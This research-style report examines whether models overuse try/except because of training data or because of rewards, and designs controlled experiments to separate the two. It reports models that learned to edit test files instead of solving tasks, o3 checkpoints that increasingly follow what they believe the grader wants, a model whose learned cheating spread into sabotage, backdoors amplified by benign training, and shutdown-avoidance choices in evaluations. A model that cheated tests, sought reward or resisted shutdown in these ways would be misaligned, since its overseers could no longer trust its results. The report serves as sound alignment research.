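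### Results from four o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four evenly spaced checkpoints from a single RL run during o3's training. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints are not the o3 that the public used.

Four parties make six pairs. With three style choices and two directions for each pair, the researchers needed 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 144 in total. They tested each model on 14 coding evaluations, with about 300 samples per evaluation. Ten of the evaluations place a small programming task inside an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report. For the style results, the researchers scored only the style of the code.

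Averaged over the three style choices and all 14 evaluations, the gaps between the grader and each of the other parties (users, the leadership and EU law) trended upward in the grader's favour during training. The gaps among those other parties changed much less. If later checkpoints had just become more responsive to documents about anyone, all the gaps should have grown.

Højmark and colleagues also estimated the probability that each gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first. For the average over all 14 evaluations, it was 1.000 against each of the three other parties. The results for the four main evaluations are more mixed:

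| Evaluation | Task | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python Tasks | Write a small function | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Broken Promises Coding | Finish a program that requires breaking a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Ethical-Dilemma Coding | Resolve a dilemma and write code for it | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Agentic Coding | Solve programming exercises as an agent | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |

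These numbers are probabilities that the gap grew and don't measure how much it grew. In Ethical-Dilemma Coding, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. In Agentic Coding, the evidence that the gap grew is weak for every party compared with the grader. In the ten other evaluations, the probability that the gap grew was above 0.95 in 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader.

The researchers do not know why the rise was weaker in those two evaluations. The tasks may be less likely to trigger reasoning about a grader, or less likely to trigger recall of the documents. Either way, the weaker rise limits what the result can explain about overuse of try/except, because Agentic Coding is the closest of the four evaluations to the everyday work that programmers complain about.

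The probabilities also overstate how certain the results are. They account for the limited number of programs sampled from each fine-tuned model, but the researchers fine-tuned only one model for each combination, and a second attempt would give a somewhat different result. When the researchers repeated one combination five times on a smaller open model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%, a spread of 0.30 in log-odds. The five attempts shared more than 80% of their documents, so the real variation is probably larger. A different RL run might also show a different trend.

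The researchers found a similar pattern for honesty. The late checkpoint's honesty depended more than the early checkpoint's on what the grader supposedly wanted.

### Try/except on its own

The published o3 trend averages three style choices, so it could rise even if the model's response to beliefs about try/except stayed the same. For example, if the gap in log-odds grew by 1.5 each for quotation marks and comprehensions but didn't change for try/except, the average would still grow by 1.0.

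Højmark and colleagues checked whether the three choices tend to agree, using the three versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please someone. Of the nine correlations they calculated between the gaps for different style choices, eight were 0.86 or higher and one was 0.54. This suggests that the choices reflect a common tendency, but each correlation uses only three pairs of parties, and none involves o3.

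Before the o3 checkpoints were trained on any invented documents, their try/except rate on Short Python Tasks stayed about the same distance from whichever was nearer, 0% or 100%. The rates for comprehensions and quotation marks moved somewhat closer to 0% or 100% across the checkpoints.

Apart from the gaps, this is the most direct evidence on whether a leading company's model came to use more try/except during RL. It shows no sign of a large change, such as a rise from 5% to 20%, which would have moved the rate clearly away from the end of the scale. But the tasks were small functions, the count compared try/except with `assert`, and nobody judged whether the handlers were needed. The habit could also have formed before the first of the four checkpoints.

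### Models trained to cheat tests

The researchers then applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with test-based rewards. The models were versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks.

On Short Python Tasks, the cheating models followed the grader more than the originals did. For list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. For try/except alone, the gap was also larger in both cheating models.

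The try/except result did not carry over to the Broken Promises Coding evaluation, where both versions of Kimi K2.5 almost never used try/except, whichever party supposedly wanted it. Only about 1% of their reasoning on these runs mentioned what the documents had taught them. Log-odds are unreliable when try/except is this rare. If one version used it in none of 300 programs and the other in two, the log-odds gap would be 1.10.

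This comparison is stronger evidence about the effect of rewards than the o3 trend, because each cheating model can be compared with its original. It suggests that rewards a model can exploit make it more sensitive to what it believes the grader wants, even on style choices unrelated to editing test files. But it does not show that the cheating models overused try/except when nobody had taught them a preference. Ordinary coding tasks probably offer fewer chances to cheat, so training on them may have a smaller effect.

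### Other explanations for the rise in o3

Later checkpoints may simply recall the documents more often during tasks. In the ten evaluations with ethical conflicts, the researchers looked at the 20% of answers with the longest reasoning. About 1% of these mentioned the documents' content at the first checkpoint, compared with 11% at the last.

To control for this, Højmark and colleagues kept only the answers whose reasoning correctly recalled a party's preference. The average gap still grew against each of the three other parties, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this left at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's answers in each of those ten evaluations, and several evaluations dropped out completely. The models also almost never mentioned any party except the grader, so in most of the remaining answers the model had already thought of the grader. Part of the overall rise may therefore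 come from the models thinking of the grader more often, which could count as part of reward-seeking or as an alternative to it, depending on the definition.

Several other explanations look less likely. The rise remained when the researchers compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning, measured it in percentage points instead of log-odds, or included garbled answers. When asked, all four checkpoints gave the grader's preference correctly almost every time. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was similar for every party.

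One untested explanation is that as a model becomes better at programming, it may connect code more closely with grading in general, without caring more about reward. The researchers suggest testing this by making the grader's preferences conflict with PEP 8, Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code as grading is.

Another limit is that fine-tuning on the documents could change a model in unintended ways. The researchers also had to adjust the method many times before it worked reliably, so finding no gap in a new model could mean that the documents failed to teach the belief. They compared only four parties, and something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could influence the code more than the grader does. In the replies to the team's forum post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers expects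 that invented documents may not work on more capable models, which could notice that the information is false.

A gap also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might want to be deployed, regardless of its reward. Such a model could add exception handlers because it expects them to impress whoever decides whether to release it.

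### From following the grader to overusing try/except

The o3 results suggest that later checkpoints adapt their coding style more to what they think the grader wants. This could explain ordinary overuse only if models also believed that graders want try/except and acted on that belief when writing code for users. The experiment supplied the belief, so it gives no evidence that real graders reward try/except, that models normally think they do, or that the habit began this way. Reward-seeking could even reduce the habit, because a model that expected its grader to prefer short code would leave out needless handlers.

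Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that awareness of a grader increased during training and was lower in deployment. According to passages quoted in the replies to *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness during coding tasks. Behaviours that graders seemed to encourage became less common, and the model's reward fell. The effects were mostly on style and presentation.

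This makes it more plausible that a coding habit could depend on an imagined grader, though the passages do not mention exception handlers. They also describe another cause, since making the training tasks look more like real use changed some of the same behaviours considerably but reduced awareness of the grader modestly at most.

An investigator can test whether reward-seeking contributes to the overuse of try/except by giving a model the same programming tasks with and without signs of grading, such as a visible test file or a mention of a score. If it does, and the model expects graders to like error handling, the model should write more needless handlers when those signs are present. A visible test file can also reveal what the program has to do, so the tests should contain nothing about errors that the request doesn't already state.

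A more direct test would be to teach the model that graders dislike needless handlers. Without any change in rewards, the habit should then weaken if it depends on what the model believes graders want, but mostly remain if it came only from imitation or direct reinforcement. The documents would have to describe graders and users as wanting different things, as in the original experiment, so that the model does not conclude that users dislike handlers too. The researchers have published their documents, so outsiders could adapt them and use them on models with public checkpoints, such as OLMo 3.

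## Designing a training experiment that separates the causes

A developer can separate the effects of training data and rewards by training several models that differ only in those two respects and counting the needless try/except blocks each one writes. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on exception handling, but recent experiments on other model behaviors are similar enough to guide the design.

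The simplest version uses two corpora and two rewards. The natural corpus contains code as people wrote it. The rewritten corpus contains the same code, except that every needless handler fails fast. The neutral reward gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other. The crash-penalising reward does the same, except that a program gets −0.5 if it stops with an exception that the tests do not require.

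Pairing each corpus with each reward gives four kinds of model. Training only two, one with the natural corpus and the crash penalty and one with neither, would take less compute but would show only the combined effect of corpus and reward.

The neutral reward gives crashes and wrong answers the same score, but it can still favor exception handlers because they can help programs pass the tests. The investigator should first measure how often this happens.

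### Holding everything else fixed

A corpus contains millions of functions, so a language model has to do the rewriting. It should rewrite both versions of the corpus, as with the paired answers used to test reward models, removing the handlers from one and keeping them in the natural one. Removing handlers makes code shorter, so the two models being compared should train on the same number of tokens rather than the same number of files.

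All the models need the same fine-tuning examples, in the same order. If 20% of the functions in those examples had needless handlers, every model might end up near 20%, which would hide the effect of the different corpora. Using examples with only needed handlers avoids this, but it also means the main experiment can't test whether fine-tuning examples contribute to the overuse.

The length of fine-tuning matters too. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports starting reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the fine-tuning examples. Training eventually collapsed when it started after 1 or 16 passes, even though the model had scored higher after 16 passes than after 8 before reinforcement learning.

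During reinforcement learning, the investigator should give every model the same tasks and the same number of programs per task, then compare the models after the same fixed number of updates. Picking each model's best checkpoint instead would introduce a bias. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark, rather than using a fixed budget, raised average scores by 1.98 points for the standard methods and 1.71 for the new ones.

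The training algorithm must also stay the same. Zhao and colleagues found that a single answer format took over under PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, but the shift was only mild under expert iteration, which repeatedly fine-tunes the base model on correct answers.

Pass rate is harder to control because it is a result of training. Suppose that after 600 updates, the neutral model passes 60% of its tasks and writes needless handlers in 12% of functions, while the crash-penalty model passes 66% and writes them in 30%. The crash-penalty model had reached a 60% pass rate after 400 updates, when its handler rate was 26%. The gap in handler rates is 18 percentage points with equal training and 14 with equal pass rates. Reporting both gaps is best because the second comparison gives the models different amounts of training and may understate the reward's effect if handlers help programs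 pass.

Any further training can also change a model's style, whatever the reward. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes a yoked control, which can measure this effect. Two copies of a model play a game in which they choose A or B twice. One copy's rewards depend on its answers, and the other, yoked copy gets the same rewards in the same order whatever it answers. Adding a yoked copy to the handler experiment would show how much the model's use of try/except changes when rewards don't depend on its code.

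### Adding preference tuning

The developer can also test the effect of raters' preferences by adding a preference-tuning stage between fine-tuning and test-based rewards. Some models train on the original pairs of programs, and others train on the same pairs with needless handlers removed from both programs, so that they can't learn directly from the raters' choices to favor or avoid such handlers. Combining these two versions with the corpora and rewards gives eight kinds of model.

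If handlers increase only with the original pairs, the likely cause is raters' choices between programs with and without handlers. If they also increase with the edited pairs, the model may have learned a general preference for code that looks thorough and extended it to handlers. Training some models without the preference stage would show how much that stage matters.

### What each explanation predicts

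The table gives invented handler rates for the four main models, which are fine-tuned on the cleaned examples and get no preference tuning. Each row assumes that only one cause has an effect.

| Sole cause | Natural corpus, neutral reward | Natural corpus, crash penalty | Rewritten corpus, neutral reward | Rewritten corpus, crash penalty | What else should raise the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
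| Imitation of the corpus | 12% | 12% | 4% | 4% | Prompts that resemble beginners' scripts |
| Imitation of example answers | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | Restoring the original examples |
| Raters' preferences | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | Preference tuning on the original pairs |
| Test-based rewards | 4% | 12% | 4% | 12% | A larger crash penalty |
| Reward-seeking | 4% | 12% | 4% | 12% | Signs of grading in the prompt |

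Direct reinforcement and reward-seeking predict the same four rates because a model could learn from the penalty that its grader gives crashes lower scores. To tell the two apart, the experiment needs either the extra test in the last column or documents that change the model's beliefs about its grader.

### Working through a set of results

Suppose the experiment gives these rates instead:

| Corpus | Neutral reward | Crash penalty | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
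|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 12% | 30% | +18 | +1.15 |
| Rewritten | 4% | 12% | +8 | +1.19 |

Both the corpus and the reward matter, but whether their effects depend on each other varies with the scale used to measure them. In percentage points, the crash penalty has more than twice the effect on a model trained on the natural corpus than on the other model. In log-odds, the effect is nearly the same for both models, since the penalty multiplies the odds of a needless handler by a little over 3 in each.

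The log-odds result is more useful for prediction. If the reward adds about 1.17 to the log-odds whatever the starting rate, a cleaner corpus that lowered the neutral rate to 1% would give a final rate of about 3% with the crash penalty. Someone who assumed a fixed effect in percentage points would predict at least 9%.

The share of the habit that comes from the rewards depends on which factor the developer changes first. The rate rises by 26 points in total, from 4% to 30%. If the developer changes the reward first, the rate rises from 4% to 12%, and the natural corpus then raises it to 30%, so the reward accounts for 8 points, or 31% of the rise. If the developer changes the corpus first, the reward accounts for 18 points, or 69%. Both calculations are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

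Averaging the two orders gives each cause 50%, and log-odds give almost exactly the same split. But the split depends on which corpora and rewards the experiment compared. With a crash penalty of −0.1 instead of −0.5, the reward's effect and share would probably be smaller, although the natural corpus would be the same. A developer deciding what to fix would learn more from the four rates. Changing either the natural corpus or the crash penalty alone lowers the rate from 30% to 12%, and changing both lowers it to 4%.

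### Sample size and repeated training

With 1,500 functions from each of the four models, the difference between the reward's two effects in log-odds is −0.04, with a margin of error of 0.36. The data are therefore consistent with equal effects, but also with a moderate difference. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 19,000 functions per model. In percentage points, the difference is 10, with a margin of 3.4, so the same results show a clear interaction on this scale but no sign of one in log-odds.

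These margins account only for the uncertainty from sampling functions from these four models. If the developer retrained the models with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the data, the rates would differ, and sampling more functions from the original models cannot show by how much.

Runs can differ greatly. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B 60 times with the same prompts in the same order. Some runs ended with a model that claimed to have feelings, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. This is an extreme case, because the model set its own rewards and half of the runs used a different question to elicit those rewards. A fixed reward based on tests should make runs differ less.

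*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, shows how chance can affect training results even with a fixed reward. In its simulations, two actions earned the same reward and started out equally likely, but either could come to dominate, depending on which the model happened to sample more often early on. The final results varied less with larger batches and smaller updates.

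Suppose runs with different seeds vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log-odds. The developer pretrains three models on each corpus, then trains one copy of each with each reward, for 12 final models. The six differences between rewards give the average effect of the crash penalty with a margin of about 0.6, which is small enough to detect an effect of 1.17. But the difference in that effect between the two corpora has a margin of about 1.3, which is too wide to determine whether the reward works differently on them. Reducing that margin to 0.4 would take about 17 pairs of runs per corpus.

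Repeating reinforcement learning from one pretrained model takes less compute than pretraining again, but it mainly improves the estimate of the reward's effect. With only one pretrained model per corpus, even a hundred reinforcement learning runs cannot separate the effect of the corpus from chance differences between the two pretraining runs.

### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

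Running this many experiments is practical mainly with small models. Zhao and colleagues consider small models a useful guide to reinforcement learning, although model size changed which answer format became dominant in their experiments. Size could also change how strongly the reward affects the use of handlers. A small model whose programs often crash would receive the crash penalty in many more updates than a large model whose programs rarely do.

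The experiment should use at least three model sizes, such as 150 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. If the reward's effect in log-odds stays about the same across them, we can reasonably expect a similar effect in a somewhat larger model. If the effect shrinks steadily or changes direction, the small models are a poor basis for predicting how larger ones will behave. Reporting the crash rate at each size would help explain any change in the effect.

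### Experiments that changed the pretraining data

The best example of the corpus half of this design is about whether models imitate descriptions of AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI systems. They then asked questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as an AI avoiding shutdown to preserve itself. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action on questions related to the added documents:

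| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the data. Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a system prompt encouraging good behaviour, the rates were 34% for the model trained on ordinary data and 9% for the model also trained on documents about well-behaved AI. So a difference in the corpus can persist through later training, though the later training here did not include test-based rewards.

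Adding good examples worked much better than removing the text about AI. Rewriting a needless handler both removes a bad example and adds a fail-fast one. Training on a third corpus that leaves out the functions with needless handlers would show which change matters more.

Later training can also reverse which of two models behaves better. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved worst before fine-tuning, but afterwards it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct when a model has already seen plenty of it. If the same were true of exception handlers, training on the rewritten corpus could lower the base model's rate of using them but raise the finished model's rate.

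The study's main weakness for this purpose is that it had only one pretraining run per dataset. The reported error bars show variation across eight wordings of the questions, not across repeated training runs. The difference between 45% and 9% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 45% and 51% could be.

Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, so six would take 120,000. Tice and colleagues also found that adding the documents only during mid-training, which used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, gave most of the benefit. If training time is proportional to tokens, one shared pretraining run followed by six separate mid-training runs would take about 29,000 hours. This design would test whether better data late in pretraining can change the habit, but it wouldn't show whether the earlier data caused it.

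### Experiments that planted a habit before changing the reward

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) controlled a model's starting habits by fine-tuning it on a mixture of responses from two invented characters. "Alice" correctly answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. After fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model acted as each character about half the time.

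The researchers then rewarded correct answers only on questions labelled A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions when they were labelled B. They repeated this with five seeds and saw the same pattern in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Reinforcement learning had selected a whole character, including behaviour that the reward never measured. Needless handlers could spread the same way if they were part of a programming style that passes more tests. To check, the investigator should also count handlers on types of task excluded from reinforcement learning. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research found that behaviour can spread even further. They gave a pretrained model documents or prompts about ways to cheat on tests, then trained it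 in some of Anthropic's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also attempted sabotage in other settings.

A low rate of try/except handlers before reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the earlier training data is harmless. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used fine-tuning to plant a behaviour that appeared in at most 0.2% of answers. Ordinary rewards later raised that rate to 40–98% on training tasks because the behaviour helped the model answer correctly. If 0.1% of functions contained a handler, a test of 1,500 functions would find only one or two.

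Barzdukas and colleagues also proved a result about habits that earn equal reward. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed kinds of answer, where kind *i* has probability *w*ᵢ and average reward *r*ᵢ. If training follows the slope of the average reward *R*, the logarithm of the ratio between two equally rewarded kinds changes at the rate

d/dt ln(*w*₁/*w*₂) = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*r* − *R*),

where *r* is the reward they share. If both kinds earn the highest reward and some other answers earn less, *r* − *R* is positive, so whichever kind is more common at the start keeps gaining on the other. It gains because the model samples it more often, so more updates reinforce it.

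Suppose 40% of a model's programs work, and 20% of those working programs contain a needless handler. According to this model of training, that share falls to about 11% by the time 80% of programs work, even though the handler never reduced the reward. If the share had started at 80%, it would have risen to 89%.

This happens only if the model learns each kind of program as a unit. If it chose the handler separately from the rest of the solution, equal rewards would not raise or lower the rate of handler use. A real model is probably somewhere in between, so the neutral reward may change that rate. The investigator can check for this by comparing each neutral-reward model with its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning.

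### Traits that help across many environments

The crossed experiment shows whether a reward increases the habit, but not why one trait spreads faster than another during training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) addresses this second question with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes and quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been verbal. The paper reports that the framework held up in tests on several reinforcement learning setups.

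The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of compute, training on more varied environments (kinds of task, each with its grader) favours traits that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is plausible. Suppose a developer can make 1,000 updates. A trick that works in only one environment gains 0.10 in log-odds per update there, and a general trait gains 0.03 per update everywhere. If all the updates use one environment, the trick gains 100 and the general trait 30. If the developer divides the updates equally among ten environments, each with its own trick, every trick gains 10 and the general trait still gains 30. The general trait gains more than any single trick once there are four or more environments.

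*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same idea, also includes how common reward-seeking is before training. In this model, reward-seeking that starts out rare can still dominate in the end if there is enough extra variety.

Training in many environments could increase or reduce needless handlers, depending on the graders. A model can add a broad handler without knowing what might go wrong, so the same habit can apply across many tasks. If many environments penalise crashes or barely check results, each could reinforce the habit a little until it becomes a default. But if half of them require an exception for bad input, the rewards and penalties could cancel out. Reward-seeking works in both kinds of environment, because the model would write handlers only where it expected them to score well.

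The developer could test this by training two versions of each of the four models, one on a single kind of task and the other on 20 kinds, with the same total number of updates. Both versions would then be tested on a kind of task that neither has seen. If most graders in training rewarded catching exceptions, a general habit of doing so should be stronger in the version trained on 20 kinds. A reward-seeking model should write more or fewer handlers depending on what the new grader seems to reward.

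### Cheaper designs with open models

Someone who can't afford to pretrain a model from scratch can continue pretraining an existing one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) came with a software package for doing this with OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The investigator would continue pretraining one copy of the base model on natural code and another on the rewritten version, then train each with both rewards. But the base model has already seen plenty of natural code, so a small difference between the copies could mean either that the corpus has little effect or that the rewritten code came too late to change the habit.

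The same study shows that researchers can run many pretraining experiments in a single training run, as long as they check whether the experiments affect one another. A test of needless handlers could use 40 invented software libraries. In the training files, code that calls 20 of them would have needless handlers, and code that calls the other 20 would fail fast. If the trained model writes more handlers around calls to the first group than the second, it has learned the habit from the data. But it may also apply some of the habit to the second group, so the difference between the groups could understate the corpus's full effect.

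Another option is to fine-tune each of two existing base models separately on each of two sets of examples. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used this design, with three seeds, to trace 32 cognitive biases. Pretraining is the likelier cause if models with the same base have more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same examples, and it seems to have been the main source of these biases. The same design could trace the overuse of try/except to pretraining, but it couldn't show that the handlers in the pretraining code were responsible, because two base models differ in much more than the handlers they were trained on.

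Testing only the rewards takes even less compute, because the investigator can train copies of one open checkpoint with the two rewards. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result on training models to have good traits. They used 100 updates with 32 prompts each and 16 answers per prompt, or 51,200 answers in total, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The training worked well on GPT-OSS-20B but much less well on two newer models, so a test of exception handlers should also use more than one model. This design can show that a crash penalty can increase overuse of try/except, but not whether the companies used such a penalty or how the result depends on the corpus.

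The investigator can use fine-tuning to set how often a model uses try/except before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic proposes fine-tuning models to show a trait that doesn't affect reward in varying shares of their answers, then checking whether the trait survives reinforcement learning. Here, models could be fine-tuned to include exception handlers in 5%, 20% or 50% of their programs, then trained with the neutral reward. If handler use rises in models that started with a high share and falls in those that started with a low one, the result would match the proof by Barzdukas and colleagues. But a habit from a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to change than one from a long pretraining run.

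Researchers can also use open checkpoints to repeat the experiment that changes a model's beliefs about its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did this with OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after test-based training, and did not find the rise in reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues reported for o3. The two models were trained differently, so the results do not contradict each other. OLMo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or the method may have failed to detect it.

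### With only public access to a model

Someone who can only prompt a commercial model can't change its training, but can still run controlled experiments on the prompt. For example, they could request the same 500 functions inside files that resemble either a beginner's script or a well-maintained library, with and without a note that hidden tests will score the code. A large effect from the surrounding file would suggest imitation, and a large effect from the note would suggest sensitivity to grading. Neither result would show where the model learned the behavior, because it could have picked up the link between tests and defensive code from the corpus without being rewarded for it.

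Running the same prompts on successive releases can show when the habit changed but not why, because companies usually change the data, the rewards and often the size of the model between releases. If a company sells fine-tuning for one of its models, the investigator can test how easily the habit changes. Suppose fine-tuning on 200 fail-fast examples lowers the handler rate from 20% to 3%, even on tasks unlike the examples. The habit would then be easy to remove, but it could still have come from either the corpus or rewards.
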